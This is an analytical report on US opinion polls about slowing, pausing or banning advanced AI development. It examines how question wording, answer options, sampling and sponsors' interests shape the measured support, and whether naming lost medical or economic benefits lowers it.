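# How naming economic and medical benefits changes support for AI slowdowns

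## The poll questions and the level of support they start from

Since 2023 pollsters have regularly asked people, mostly in the United States, whether artificial intelligence (AI) development should slow down, pause or stop, and majorities usually say it should. By the autumn of 2026, leaders of the companies that build the most advanced systems were calling for a slowdown, President Trump was resisting one because he feared China would gain an advantage, and two members of Congress had announced a bill to ban one class of AI and pause another.

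People who favor fast development expect AI to speed up the search for new drugs and raise economic growth. Slowing development might delay or lose some of these benefits. Most polls don't mention this possibility. Those that do get varied answers, which could mean that the public accepts the loss, that its support depends on how the question is worded, or that it wants safety rules rather than a halt.

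### Slowing, pausing and banning

"Restraint" covers several different proposals. In a slowdown, development continues at a lower pace. A pause is a temporary halt to some development, usually until a stated condition is met, such as having safety rules in place. A ban is a legal prohibition on building certain systems, either permanently or for a stated time. Safeguards, which polls also call guardrails or standards, are binding safety and security requirements under which development continues. People distinguish between these proposals. For instance, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

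Real proposals mix the categories. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause "advanced" AI until a federal regulator has established safety rules, according to a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence generally means AI that surpasses human abilities across nearly all intellectual tasks, though poll definitions vary. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes the bill's target as programs that surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down, which is a narrower class.

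In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked respondents about what it calls an outright ban on systems more powerful than today's. Despite the label, the ban would last only until research proves such systems safe, so it is much closer to a pause than to the permanent half of the Sanders-Casar bill.

The difference between a pause and a permanent ban matters most when a question names a benefit that people could lose, because a pause delays the benefit and a permanent ban may prevent it. If AI would have produced a cancer drug in 2030 and a pause moves the date to 2032, everyone who needs the drug after 2032 still gets it. The loss falls on the people who needed it in between, some of whom will die before it arrives. If a law permanently forbids the only kind of system that could have found the drug, nobody gets it. A pause has the same effect if the condition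 for ending it is never met.

Slower growth differs a little from delayed cures because even a temporary slowdown can leave a lasting gap. If a pause holds growth to 2% a year for two years when it would otherwise have been 3%, the economy ends up about 2% smaller than it would have been. It stays about 2% smaller after growth returns to 3%, unless growth exceeds 3% for a while to catch up. Respondents can't learn this from a phrase like "slower economic growth."

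### One proposal, five question formats

Pollsters can ask about the same policy in several formats. The table shows an invented proposal worded in each format relevant to this subject. The proposal would pause the training of AI systems more powerful than today's until Congress passes safety rules.

| Format | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| One-sided question | "Some scientists warn that AI could escape human control. They propose pausing the training of more powerful AI until Congress passes safety rules. Do you support or oppose this?" |
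| "Even if" question | "Would you support or oppose pausing the training of more powerful AI until Congress passes safety rules, even if it means that new medicines arrive later?" |
| Pro-and-con question | "Supporters of a pause say it would give Congress time to write safety rules. Opponents say it would delay new medicines. Do you support or oppose a pause?" |
| Forced choice | "Which is closer to your view? We should pause the training of more powerful AI until Congress passes safety rules. Or: companies should keep training more powerful AI so that new medicines arrive sooner." |
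| Split-sample experiment | A random half of respondents get "Would you support or oppose a pause?" and the other half get the same question with "even if it means that new medicines arrive later" added. |

A one-sided question describes a proposal, or the reasons for it, without the case against. It can still be useful because it shows how much support an idea has before anybody attacks it. The "even if" question names a downside and treats it as certain, but doesn't say how large it is. "Later" might mean six months or twenty years, and each respondent assumes their own number.

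A pro-and-con question presents the downsides of a pause only as opponents' claims, so respondents who disbelieve those claims can support the pause without accepting any downsides. It therefore tests willingness to accept downsides less well than the "even if" version does, but it more closely resembles a political debate.

Forced-choice questions are the hardest to interpret, because the share of people who pick a pause depends on the alternative. Someone may prefer a pause to "no rules whatever" but readily choose strict safety testing over a pause. The share also depends on whether the pollster offers "not sure", because without it people with no opinion have to pick one of the policies.

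Only the split-sample experiment directly measures the effect of the added words, because it randomly assigns respondents to one version of the question. A difference in support between an "even if" question in one poll and a question without that clause in another could also come from other differences between the polls, such as their dates, samples or preceding questions.

### Who answers, and what the margin of error covers

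Pollsters recruit respondents in two main ways, through probability panels and opt-in panels. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a probability panel, which people cannot volunteer to join. Pew mails letters to a random sample of households from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and selects the adult with the next birthday in each household. People sign themselves up for an opt-in panel, usually for payment, and the pollster draws its sample from these volunteers.

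Pollsters then weight the answers, counting some people's more and others' less until the sample matches the population on traits like age, education and past vote. Weighting corrects a shortage of older people well enough, but not differences that the weights don't capture. For example, people who sign up to answer questions online for money may feel differently about technology from people of the same age and education who would never do so. Probability panels have a milder version of this problem. Pew reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for its November 2026 survey, after accounting for everyone who declined at recruitment or dropped out later.

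The margin of error describes how far a result may stray because the pollster asked a sample and not everyone. For a simple random sample the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share giving an answer and $n$ the number of respondents. If the pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would land within that distance of the true figure. For 1,007 people and a share of 50% the formula gives 3.1 points. AIPI publishes 4.2 points for a sample of that size, presumably because unequal weights make a sample less informative than its headcount suggests. When the comparison is between two polls, the margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so two polls with a margin of 3.5 points each can differ by almost 5 points through chance.

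Opt-in panels aren't randomly drawn, so the published margin of error holds only if the weighted volunteers behave like a random sample. For both opt-in and randomly recruited panels, the margin doesn't account for the effect of question wording. If a question pushes people towards "yes", surveying more people won't reduce that bias.

### The pace of AI

Among questions that don't mention a downside to slowing AI, the most common asks about the pace of AI development. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) asked it of 2,140 adults from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI in the United States is developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay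 and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% said "about right". Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast.

The Economist/YouGov (2026) recorded the year's highest figure on 9 to 11 May, when 71% of 1,549 adult citizens answered "too fast", 27% "the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". YouGov (2026), reporting on the same poll, puts the "too fast" share at 79% among people aged 65 and over and 64% among those under 30. Three weeks later, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 people a similar question, and 65% answered "too quickly".

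Most of the six-point drop since May in the share saying "too quickly" probably comes from an added "don't know" option rather than from the public becoming less concerned. YouGov (2026) compares the two results and fairly calls the questions "similar", but only the later one offered "don't know", which 12% chose. If those people are left out, the share saying "too quickly" is 74%, slightly above the May figure. The table repeats this calculation for other polls, including Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the 2023 AIMS survey of attitudes to AI, reported in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*.

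| Poll | Reported by | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those who chose a pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | The Economist/YouGov | 71% | 27% | 2% | no such option | 71% |
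| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | The Economist/YouGov | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Ortutay and Sanders | 64% | 27% | 8% | none reported | 65% |

YouGov (2026) draws its Economist samples from an opt-in panel and Pew uses a probability panel, but when both offered an unsure option, their results were within a few points of each other, so YouGov's volunteers do not look very unusual on this question. After excluding undecided respondents, AP-NORC found more people saying "too slow" and fewer saying "too fast" than the other two. It asked about AI in the United States in particular, which may or may not explain the difference. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a lower figure from the same month, with only half of voters saying that AI is moving too fast. A range from half to about seven in ten summarizes the 2026 results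 better than any single number.

### From pace to policy

People can think AI is moving too fast and still doubt that Congress would improve matters, so questions about a specific measure are a better starting point. The cleanest is in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, by the survey company Verasight. Between 30 July and 4 August 2025, Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a temporary pause on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. It found 67% in favor, 16% against and 17% not sure, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Verasight recruits its panel partly through random addresses and random text messages and partly through online targeting, so the sample falls between a probability sample and an opt-in sample.

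This question is one-sided because it opens by crediting the idea to "some experts", gives a reasonable-sounding condition for ending the pause, and includes no argument against pausing. The 67% support consists of 36% who strongly favor a pause and 31% who somewhat favor it. People in the second group would probably be the first to drop their support if the question named a drawback.

A year later, the polling firm Data for Progress surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar proposal. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with majority support among Democrats (72%), independents (70%) and Republicans (63%). The question covered both the temporary pause and the permanent ban on superintelligence, so some supporters may have wanted only one of them. Still, support was nearly the same as in Verasight's poll, and roughly two-thirds is a fair baseline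 for a pause when the question doesn't mention its downsides. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9 to 13 October 2026 found similar support for more AI regulation in general. Two-thirds said the federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

These polls don't measure what people would give up. AP-NORC asked respondents to rate government priorities one at a time. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the US economy highly. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China. Since nobody had to rank the priorities, a respondent could call both human control and economic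 growth very important without having to consider the conflict between them.

Naming a benefit that a pause would sacrifice deters only people who believe in that benefit. In the May Economist/YouGov poll, 64% thought it unlikely that AI will create economic gains that benefit everyone. In the October ABC poll, only 13% saw a big chance of AI creating many new jobs, and 20% saw a big chance of it making people more productive. Someone who expects no gains for people like themselves can support a pause "even if" it slows growth without expecting to lose anything. Their answer is sincere, but it is poor evidence that they would put safety ahead of prosperity.

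### The AIPI surveys and the sponsors' interests

Much of the evidence on how naming economic and medical benefits affects support comes from organizations that want a particular policy. The largest source, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), is a US nonprofit that TIME describes as advocating "a more cautious path" in AI development. AIPI's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) includes a statement from an officer of a separate group, the AI Policy Network, who uses the results to call for AI legislation "now". The Future of Life Institute led the 2023 open letter for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. In its own survey, reported in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% of adults favored an "immediate pause". Pew, AP-NORC and the news organizations have no comparable campaign on AI.

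A survey can still be useful when its sponsor has an interest in the result, because the answers are usually genuine. But the sponsor chooses which costs to mention, how to phrase them and which result to put in the headline, so the exact wording (which pollsters publish in documents called toplines) deserves more attention than the summary. Disinterested polls also find about two-thirds of respondents worried about the pace of AI, which is some reassurance about the baseline but not about questions that only advocates have asked.

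Several of those questions come from two AIPI surveys. *The AI Safety Majority* surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 through opt-in web panels from Cint Exchange. AIPI weighted the results by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The margin of error is 4.2 points. Most of the policy items are forced choices, which AIPI describes as setting each option against its strongest objection. Likely voters are a narrower group than the adults Pew and AP-NORC interview.

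The older survey, the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, had 1,053 respondents from web panels and a margin of error of 4.9 points. Its heading gives the date as 3 May without a year, but the year is almost certainly 2024. AIPI only began polling in the summer of 2023, and it weighted the sample to the 2020 election, which would be a strange choice after November 2024. One question also places the Biden administration's controls on chip exports to China in the previous year, which fits the rules of October 2023. AIPI ran another poll in May 2024, on the 18th.

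This survey is dated and, unlike the June one, has no listed weight for age, although AIPI lists weights for education, gender, race, survey engagement and past vote. In June 2026, AIPI found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. A sample with the wrong mix of ages could therefore be several points off on any question related to worry about AI.

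Starting support also differed widely between two of its questions, neither of which mentions a cure, a job or a price. When asked whether it would be a good thing if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", 50% of respondents agreed, 33% disagreed and 17% were not sure. When the same respondents were asked whether progress should be going faster or slower, with no third option, 83% chose slower. The first question describes a more drastic change and also lets respondents say they are not sure, so the 33-point gap has at least two causes.

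## The view that the public accepts the costs of restraint

People who hold this view take the polls at face value. They believe most of the public understands that holding AI back means giving up some economic and medical benefits, and would accept that. If they are right, support should stay near the two-thirds baseline when a question mentions these losses, and in several polls it is well above that.

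### Safety over speed

Gallup obtained one of the most lopsided results in April and May 2025, in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works to keep the United States ahead in AI and other technologies. Respondents chose between two priorities for the government, each stated with its drawback. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more ...". Only 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing those rules, and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% chose the rules, as did 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents. SCSP has more reason to promote speed than caution, so its interests don't easily explain the result.

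Other answers in the survey make it harder to argue that only AI's detractors chose the rules. Since 79% of adults said it is important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% chose the rules, at least 59% must have given both answers. Also, 31% of adults trusted AI somewhat or fully to make fair and unbiased decisions, and Vigers and Lall put that share at 30% among those who chose the rules. So about 24% of all adults trusted AI and chose the rules, which is roughly three-quarters of everyone who trusted it. These respondents are less likely to be people who can support restraint without giving anything up because they expect nothing from AI. Some of them may be, though, because a person can trust AI to be fair without expecting it to cure diseases or raise wages.

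The Axios Harris poll of May 2025 offered a similar choice about companies rather than the government. Axios' *Americans to business*, which paraphrases the two options, reports that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs, while 23% wanted them to move quickly to speed breakthroughs, even if that leads to mistakes. Majorities of every generation chose the slow option, from 63% of millennials to 91% of baby boomers. The two shares add to 100%, so the question apparently had no "not sure" option.

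An older pair of questions is harder to use because published accounts disagree about the results. The questions come from the AI Policy Institute's first poll, which YouGov conducted among 1,001 voters from 18 to 21 July 2023. The institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports that 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. Vox repeated those figures and urged policymakers to take note of them. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* adds that the result was 72% to 15% in a version of the question "with more detail", but doesn't describe the detail.

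The most specific record is AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024. It includes two questions from this poll that set slower against faster development, and neither result matches the figures above:

- After reading brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose "We should speed up development".
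- With no arguments listed, 72% said that we should slow down "the development and deployment" of AI, and 12% said that we should develop and deploy it more quickly.

Humanist Perspectives also quotes AIPI as reporting 82% to 8%. AIPI's press release most likely combined the 72% from one question with the 8% from the other. The release has at least one other slip, since it gives the share of voters who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in one place and 86% in another. If so, the version with "more detail" is the second question, where the only visible extra detail is the mention of deployment. This explanation is a guess, because it doesn't account for the difference between 12% and 15%.

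Either way, the pair doesn't show whether people still support a slowdown when told what they would give up. The 82% result comes closest, because respondents had read some arguments, but AI Impacts doesn't quote those arguments. The phrase "slowly and deliberately" also makes a slowdown sound appealing, since few people want anything powerful built hastily and carelessly.

### Support after hearing the other side

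An "even if" clause describes the cost in only a few words. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked respondents about several safety measures after presenting the critics' argument against each in at least one sentence. The table shows the results from its *AI Toplines* (2026), with the arguments shortened.

| Measure | Case against it in the question | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
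| Government experts test the most advanced models before release | Too much government influence over private companies; slower American AI development | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Formal safety review before release, through an executive order | Red tape; slower innovation; too much control for officials | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Review similar to that for new drugs, against "light-touch oversight" | Red tape; slower American innovation | 68% | 20% | 12% |
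| Cybersecurity requirements for developers of powerful models | Costly compliance; slower development | 70% | 14% | 17% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | Slower innovation; too much government control | 71% | 13% | 16% |

The question on drug-style review was a forced choice, and the other four gave arguments for and against. In all five, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported every measure. Support was lower, at 55%, for shared international safety standards, where the argument against also included competition with China.

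The AI Policy Institute accurately describes its main questions as regulation "with the counterargument attached", but it is too generous in claiming that most policy items paired each option with its *strongest* objection. The critics in these questions complain about red tape, slower innovation and government control, but none mentions a delayed medicine, a lost pay rise or anything else a voter would personally miss.

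The size of the stated cost also doesn't seem to drive the answers. The questions about existing testing and the proposed bill list nearly the same two objections, a loss of speed and too much government power. Yet the bill, which would compel companies to test, gets 12 points more support. Much of the gap comes from Democrats, 56% of whom supported the existing testing and 72% the bill. The question on existing testing opens with what the federal government "has been" doing, so some Democrats may have been reacting to the Trump administration. The two questions also describe different benefits, and AIPI didn't randomly assign people to one or the other, so this remains speculation.

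The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives opponents' arguments much more space, because its respondents read a briefing and arguments on both sides before deciding. According to its report *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), experts from each side check that the briefing is balanced and the arguments are the strongest available. The program surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025, with a margin of error of 3 points. It had run a similar survey in March 2024.

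The main proposal would require tests of AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job, government benefits or coverage for medical treatment. The government or an approved third party would run the tests, and a program that failed could not go into general use. Before reaching the proposal, respondents read that AI may help create life-saving drugs, detect tumors earlier than doctors can and reduce traffic deaths. They also read that experts expect AI to add several trillion dollars to the world economy. They then rated five arguments for the proposal and five against.

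One opposing argument in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was that trying to anticipate every harm would slow development, that businesses would pass the expense on to consumers, and that "we could lose out on many possible benefits of AI". Among respondents, 60% found this argument convincing, but 84% found it convincing that caution is better than cleaning up a mess later, "even if it means slowing down some innovation". In the end, 79% favored the tests, compared with 81% in 2024, and 20% opposed them.

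These figures are the best evidence that some people accept a cost they believe is real. Even if all of the 20% who opposed the tests found the cost argument convincing, at least 40% of respondents found it convincing and still favored the tests. Disbelief in the cost can't explain their answers, as it could on an ordinary pro-and-con question.

However, the 40% should be discounted somewhat. Only 20% of respondents found the cost argument "very" convincing, and majorities found every argument on both sides at least somewhat convincing, so the test was not demanding. The cost argument also opens with the principle that government should act only on clear evidence of a problem, and some people may have agreed with that rather than with the claim about lost benefits.

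More people (69%) were convinced by the opponents' warning that federal officials would build their own biases into the tests than by their argument about lost benefits. The argument about lost benefits convinced 65% of Republicans and 53% of independents, but only 16% of Republicans opposed the tests, compared with 37% of independents. Lost benefits therefore don't seem to have been the main reason for opposition.

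The program found similar support for two related measures. Government audits of AI programs already in use had 78% support, and 74% favored requiring companies to disclose, when the government asks, how they trained their systems. The program asked for views on all of these measures only after presenting the arguments, so the results don't show how much the arguments changed support.

### Two results that add little

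The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has twice asked voters to choose between security and spreading AI's benefits. In a survey dated 3 May, almost certainly 2024, 66% said "Keeping dangerous models out of the hands of bad actors" was the more important goal of AI policy, 19% chose "Providing the benefits of AI to everyone", and 15% didn't know. In June 2026, 71% chose security, 17% chose spreading the benefits, and 12% weren't sure.

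The five-point rise may not show greater concern about security, because the AI Policy Institute had rewritten both options. The security goal became keeping powerful AI away from "America's enemies" and maintaining the country's strategic advantage. The rival goal became giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public. The security option now appeals to patriotism, while the rival option brings in freedom for AI companies, probably a less attractive cause than benefits for everyone. The two surveys also sampled slightly different groups. Even with identical wording, their combined margin of error would be about 6.5 points, so a five-point rise could be due to chance.

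Neither version provides much evidence about support for restraint. A government can keep dangerous models from terrorists by guarding them well, without slowing their development. Someone who wants to maintain America's strategic advantage may even want faster development. Most voters rank security above wider access to AI's benefits, but the questions didn't require them to give up those benefits.

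The Data for Progress poll on the Sanders-Casar bill does concern a halt, and 68% of likely voters supported the bill. But Common Dreams, which reported the result, gives neither the question's wording nor any argument against the bill that respondents heard, so the poll can't count as evidence that support holds when people are told the bill's possible drawbacks. It would be strong evidence if respondents had heard those drawbacks first.

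Voters were probably not very aware of the opposing case, even if the question included it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Data for Progress published its result within a week of his announcement, so opponents had little time to make their case. Sanders's office says the ban would cover systems with "the capacity to overthrow human governments", and if the pollster used that description, many people would have found the bill hard to oppose.

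Data for Progress also tested an opposing message in March 2023, when it surveyed 1,194 likely voters. According to AI Impacts, 56% agreed with a message in favor of slowing AI and 35% with one against. That margin is much narrower than 68% to 25%, but the polls asked different questions, with three years of AI news between them. AI Impacts also warns that Data for Progress may have an agenda and that its decision to release a survey may depend on the results. If so, its published polls would show more support for its positions than all its polls combined.

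### What respondents were giving up

Many respondents in these polls may not have felt that they were giving anything up. Slower AI development is a drawback only to people who want AI to move at least as fast as it does now, and about two-thirds of Americans think it is moving too fast. To them, Gallup's phrase "developing AI capabilities more slowly" describes an improvement, which is a second reason to choose the rules. The same is true of the warnings about slower AI development that AIPI's questions attribute to critics.

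The Axios Harris options use the word "breakthroughs", which is a better test because almost everyone likes breakthroughs. But the word could refer to a cancer drug or a more convincing video generator, and respondents who expect little from AI will probably imagine a small loss. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), which summarizes a June 2026 survey of 3,152 adults, reports that optimism about AI's impact on the economy, productivity and jobs has declined since 2025.

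Gallup's summary has no new figure for the choice between rules and speed. If a later poll repeated the 2025 question and found 85% choosing the rules, people might have become willing to sacrifice more for safety, or they might no longer think there was much to sacrifice. The answers wouldn't show which, because the question doesn't measure what people expect to lose.

The losing option in these questions is also often unattractive. In Gallup's question, faster development comes with fewer rules for safety and data security. In the same survey, Vigers and Lall found that 97% of Americans want AI safety and security to be subject to rules, so very few people were likely to choose an option that reduces them. The Axios Harris poll pairs speed with mistakes, and in AIPI's light-touch alternative to drug-style review, the government steps in "mainly after problems occur". Gallup's question has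 no option for people who are happy with both the current rules and the current pace, and they would probably join the 80%.

Polls that offer the option of keeping AI development at its current pace can find many people who choose it. In a Public First poll of 2,052 people in March 2023, 39% wanted development to continue at around the same pace, 33% wanted it to slow and 11% wanted it to accelerate, according to AI Impacts. The public has become more negative about AI since then, and the share wanting a slowdown would probably be higher today. But the result suggests that the 80% in Gallup's poll and the 77% in the Axios Harris poll include many people who would have accepted the current pace if offered it.

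Finally, most of these questions are about rules rather than a halt. Vigers and Lall note that Gallup didn't explore which rules people want to keep. The Maryland tests would apply to software that screens loan and job applications, and a company could comply without slowing its most advanced research. AIPI's measures concern the most advanced models, but they mostly govern how companies test, secure and release them. When AIPI's respondents had to choose, they preferred such safeguards to a temporary ban. A voter may accept the drawbacks of a few months of safety testing but not those of stopping development for years.

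In AIPI's 2023 poll, 72% of respondents wanted to slow AI's development and deployment, but only 49% supported "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research", with 25% opposed. The same sample answered both questions, so differences between samples can't explain the gap. As AI Impacts records them, neither question mentions a downside, so only about half supported a pause even without being told what it might delay.

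A survey by the research organization Rethink Priorities came closer to testing support for a halt against the objections to it. In April 2023, it gave 2,444 people messages for and against a pause on AI research, and 51% supported the pause while 25% opposed it. That support was well below the 80% who chose safety rules over speed in Gallup's survey.

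## The view that support depends on how the question is worded

Skeptics doubt that most people have an opinion about pausing AI until a pollster asks for one. They think people form an answer on the spot from whatever the question contains, such as a warning from experts, an appealing word like "careful", or two options with nothing in between. If they are right, support for a pause should change a good deal when the wording changes but the policy doesn't. It should also fall when a question mentions a delayed medicine or a lost pay rise, and recover when the next question mentions something frightening.

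At least in 2023, few Americans had much reason to form a view. Fewer than 1% named AI as the most important political issue (AI Impacts, *US public opinion on AI, September 2023*, 2023). In an April 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, 72% worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives (Elsey and Moss, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, 2023). Elsey and Moss caution that pollsters still have to make sure such questions bring out "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions".

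Answers about how dangerous AI is also varied widely between polls. In January 2023, 9% of people in a Monmouth University phone poll expected AI to do more good than harm. In Rethink Priorities' online survey less than three months later, 48% did. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered fewer possible answers, but Elsey and Moss don't claim to know what caused the gap. Similarly, AI Impacts found that the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction was 1% in one survey and 15% in another. Support for a pause usually depends on beliefs like these, so skeptics have reason to expect it to vary just as much between polls.

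### Slower, but not "significantly slowed"

A good example for skeptics is the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) survey of 3 May, in which 83% of voters chose slower AI progress over faster, but only 50% agreed with the statement that stopping or significantly slowing it would be good. At least 33% of the sample chose "slower" without agreeing with the statement. Some of them were unsure about it, but at least 16% of the sample chose "slower" and disagreed with the statement, since 33% disagreed and only 17% chose "faster".

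The 83% is a poor measure of how many people want a slowdown, because the lack of a middle option probably inflated it. Someone happy with the current pace had to pick a side, and "slower" may have felt like the safer answer. In the same survey, 58% of voters said they were concerned about AI, 26% were neutral and 17% were excited, so at least 25% of the sample chose "slower" without being concerned.

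The two questions also give different pictures of the parties:

| Group | Chose "slower" | Agreed that stopping or significantly slowing would be good | Smallest possible share who did the first but not the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 83% | 50% | 33% |
| Democrats | 82% | 43% | 39% |
| Independents | 80% | 35% | 45% |
| Republicans | 90% | 76% | 14% |

A pollster would report a consensus after asking only the first question and a deep divide after asking only the second. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say AI was developing too fast. The reversal may have occurred because people trust AI policy less when the other party holds the White House, although the questions and samples also differ.

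A more charitable explanation for the 33-point gap is that a voter who wants only a slight slowdown can choose "slower" and still reject the statement. AIPI's July 2023 poll supports this reading. Support ranged from 82% for going "slowly and deliberately" to 49% for a legally enforced pause, and AI Impacts records 62% support for the statement about stopping or significantly slowing progress. Support would fall this way if people were responding to each measure's severity. But the more severe measures were also phrased less appealingly, so the pattern doesn't rule out a reaction to the wording.

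*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in the 2023 AIMS survey, 48.9% of respondents said AI development was too fast, but 71.0% supported government regulation that slows it down. So at least 22% wanted the government to slow AI development even though they hadn't said it was too fast. The most likely cause is the format of the questions; severity can't explain the gap. The question about pace offered "It's fine" and "Not sure" as answers, while the policy question asked people whether they agreed with a statement beginning "I support". People without strong views tend to agree with survey statements, which researchers call acquiescence. Some respondents may also have wanted regulation for other reasons and accepted the slowdown as a side effect.

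Pollsters can also raise support by making one option sound better, as Gallup's and Axios' questions about speed arguably did. In an Ipsos poll from April 2023, 75% said "unchecked development of AI" was a bigger risk than government regulation that slows development. The word "unchecked" accounts for some of that result. TIME reports that in an AIPI poll from June 2024, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. That approach consisted of keeping tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which many supporters of rapid development would also favor.

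### The pause questions of 2023

After the Future of Life Institute published its open letter in March 2023, several pollsters asked about the pause it proposed. On 3 April, YouGov told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a worldwide pause of at least six months on certain large AI systems, and quoted the leaders' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". According to YouGov (2023), 41% strongly supported the pause, 28% somewhat supported it, 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure.

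Because the question gave only one side, YouGov tested whether that had affected the result. Between 7 and 11 April, it randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to three wordings. When the question gave no arguments, 57% supported the pause and 22% opposed it. With the original wording, 61% supported it and 19% opposed it. The third wording added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could "create enormous social and economic benefits across the economy and society". With that wording, 60% supported the pause and 20% opposed it.

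This experiment is unusually relevant because its second and third wordings differed only in the critics' sentence. Adding a claim about enormous benefits lowered support by one point. If mentioning AI's potential benefits made public support for a pause collapse, the experiment should have shown a much larger drop.

This comparison could easily have missed a smaller effect, though. With about 333 people per wording, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so the results are compatible with anything from an 8-point fall to a 6-point rise. The sentence also described the benefits only as a claim by critics, and didn't mention a cure or a pay rise. A six-month pause would delay the benefits by only about six months, which even people who believed in them might not mind much.

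Support changed more between YouGov's two polls than between the three wordings. The original question got 69% support on 3 April and 61% about a week later, a fall that chance alone probably doesn't explain. In the second poll, YouGov asked about nuclear war, pandemics and other causes of extinction before asking about the pause. That poll also covered only citizens, and by then the letter was older news. Agreement with AIPI's statement about stopping or significantly slowing AI also differed between surveys, from 62% in July 2023 to 50% in the later May survey. Skeptics are right that support isn't stable, but wording is only one possible reason why two polls disagree.

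The same problem affects comparisons with Rethink Priorities' survey of 14 April 2023, in which 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it. Elsey and Moss say they largely copied YouGov's question, but wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving the number, and added a short contrary view from "other technology leaders". They hoped these changes would reduce the pressure to give the answer the pollster seemed to want, and suggest that the more neutral framing may explain the lower support.

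The different answer options may explain the gap equally well. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 20% chose a neutral answer and 4% said they didn't know, whereas YouGov's published answers from 3 April had no neutral category. Some people who would have said "somewhat support" to YouGov may have chosen the neutral answer when they could. If so, their support was weak, but the contrary view didn't necessarily change their minds. Among people who took a side, 67% supported the pause in Rethink Priorities' survey and 75% did with YouGov's two-sided wording.

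The remaining gap may come from the samples. Rethink Priorities recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. It then adjusted the results with a statistical model that estimated support for each combination of traits such as age, sex, education and party, and weighted those estimates by each group's share of the population. Like ordinary weighting, this can't correct for traits that the model leaves out.

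An informal survey on Prolific, which an individual later posted online, found more people against a pause than for it. It asked 1,484 people in the United States whether they agreed with the statement "I support a pause on further AI research". Unlike YouGov's question, the statement gave no time limit and covered AI research in general rather than "some kinds" of development. It also didn't say whether other countries would pause, and many respondents wrote that they would support a worldwide pause but not one by the United States alone.

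The result is weak evidence of national opinion. The sample matched the population on sex, age and ethnicity, but not on education or party, and participants earned about ten pence each. Still, the survey wasn't slanted against a pause, since it linked to two videos and two public statements warning about AI. Few participants can have studied them, because the videos last about two and a half minutes in total and half the participants finished the whole survey within 82 seconds.

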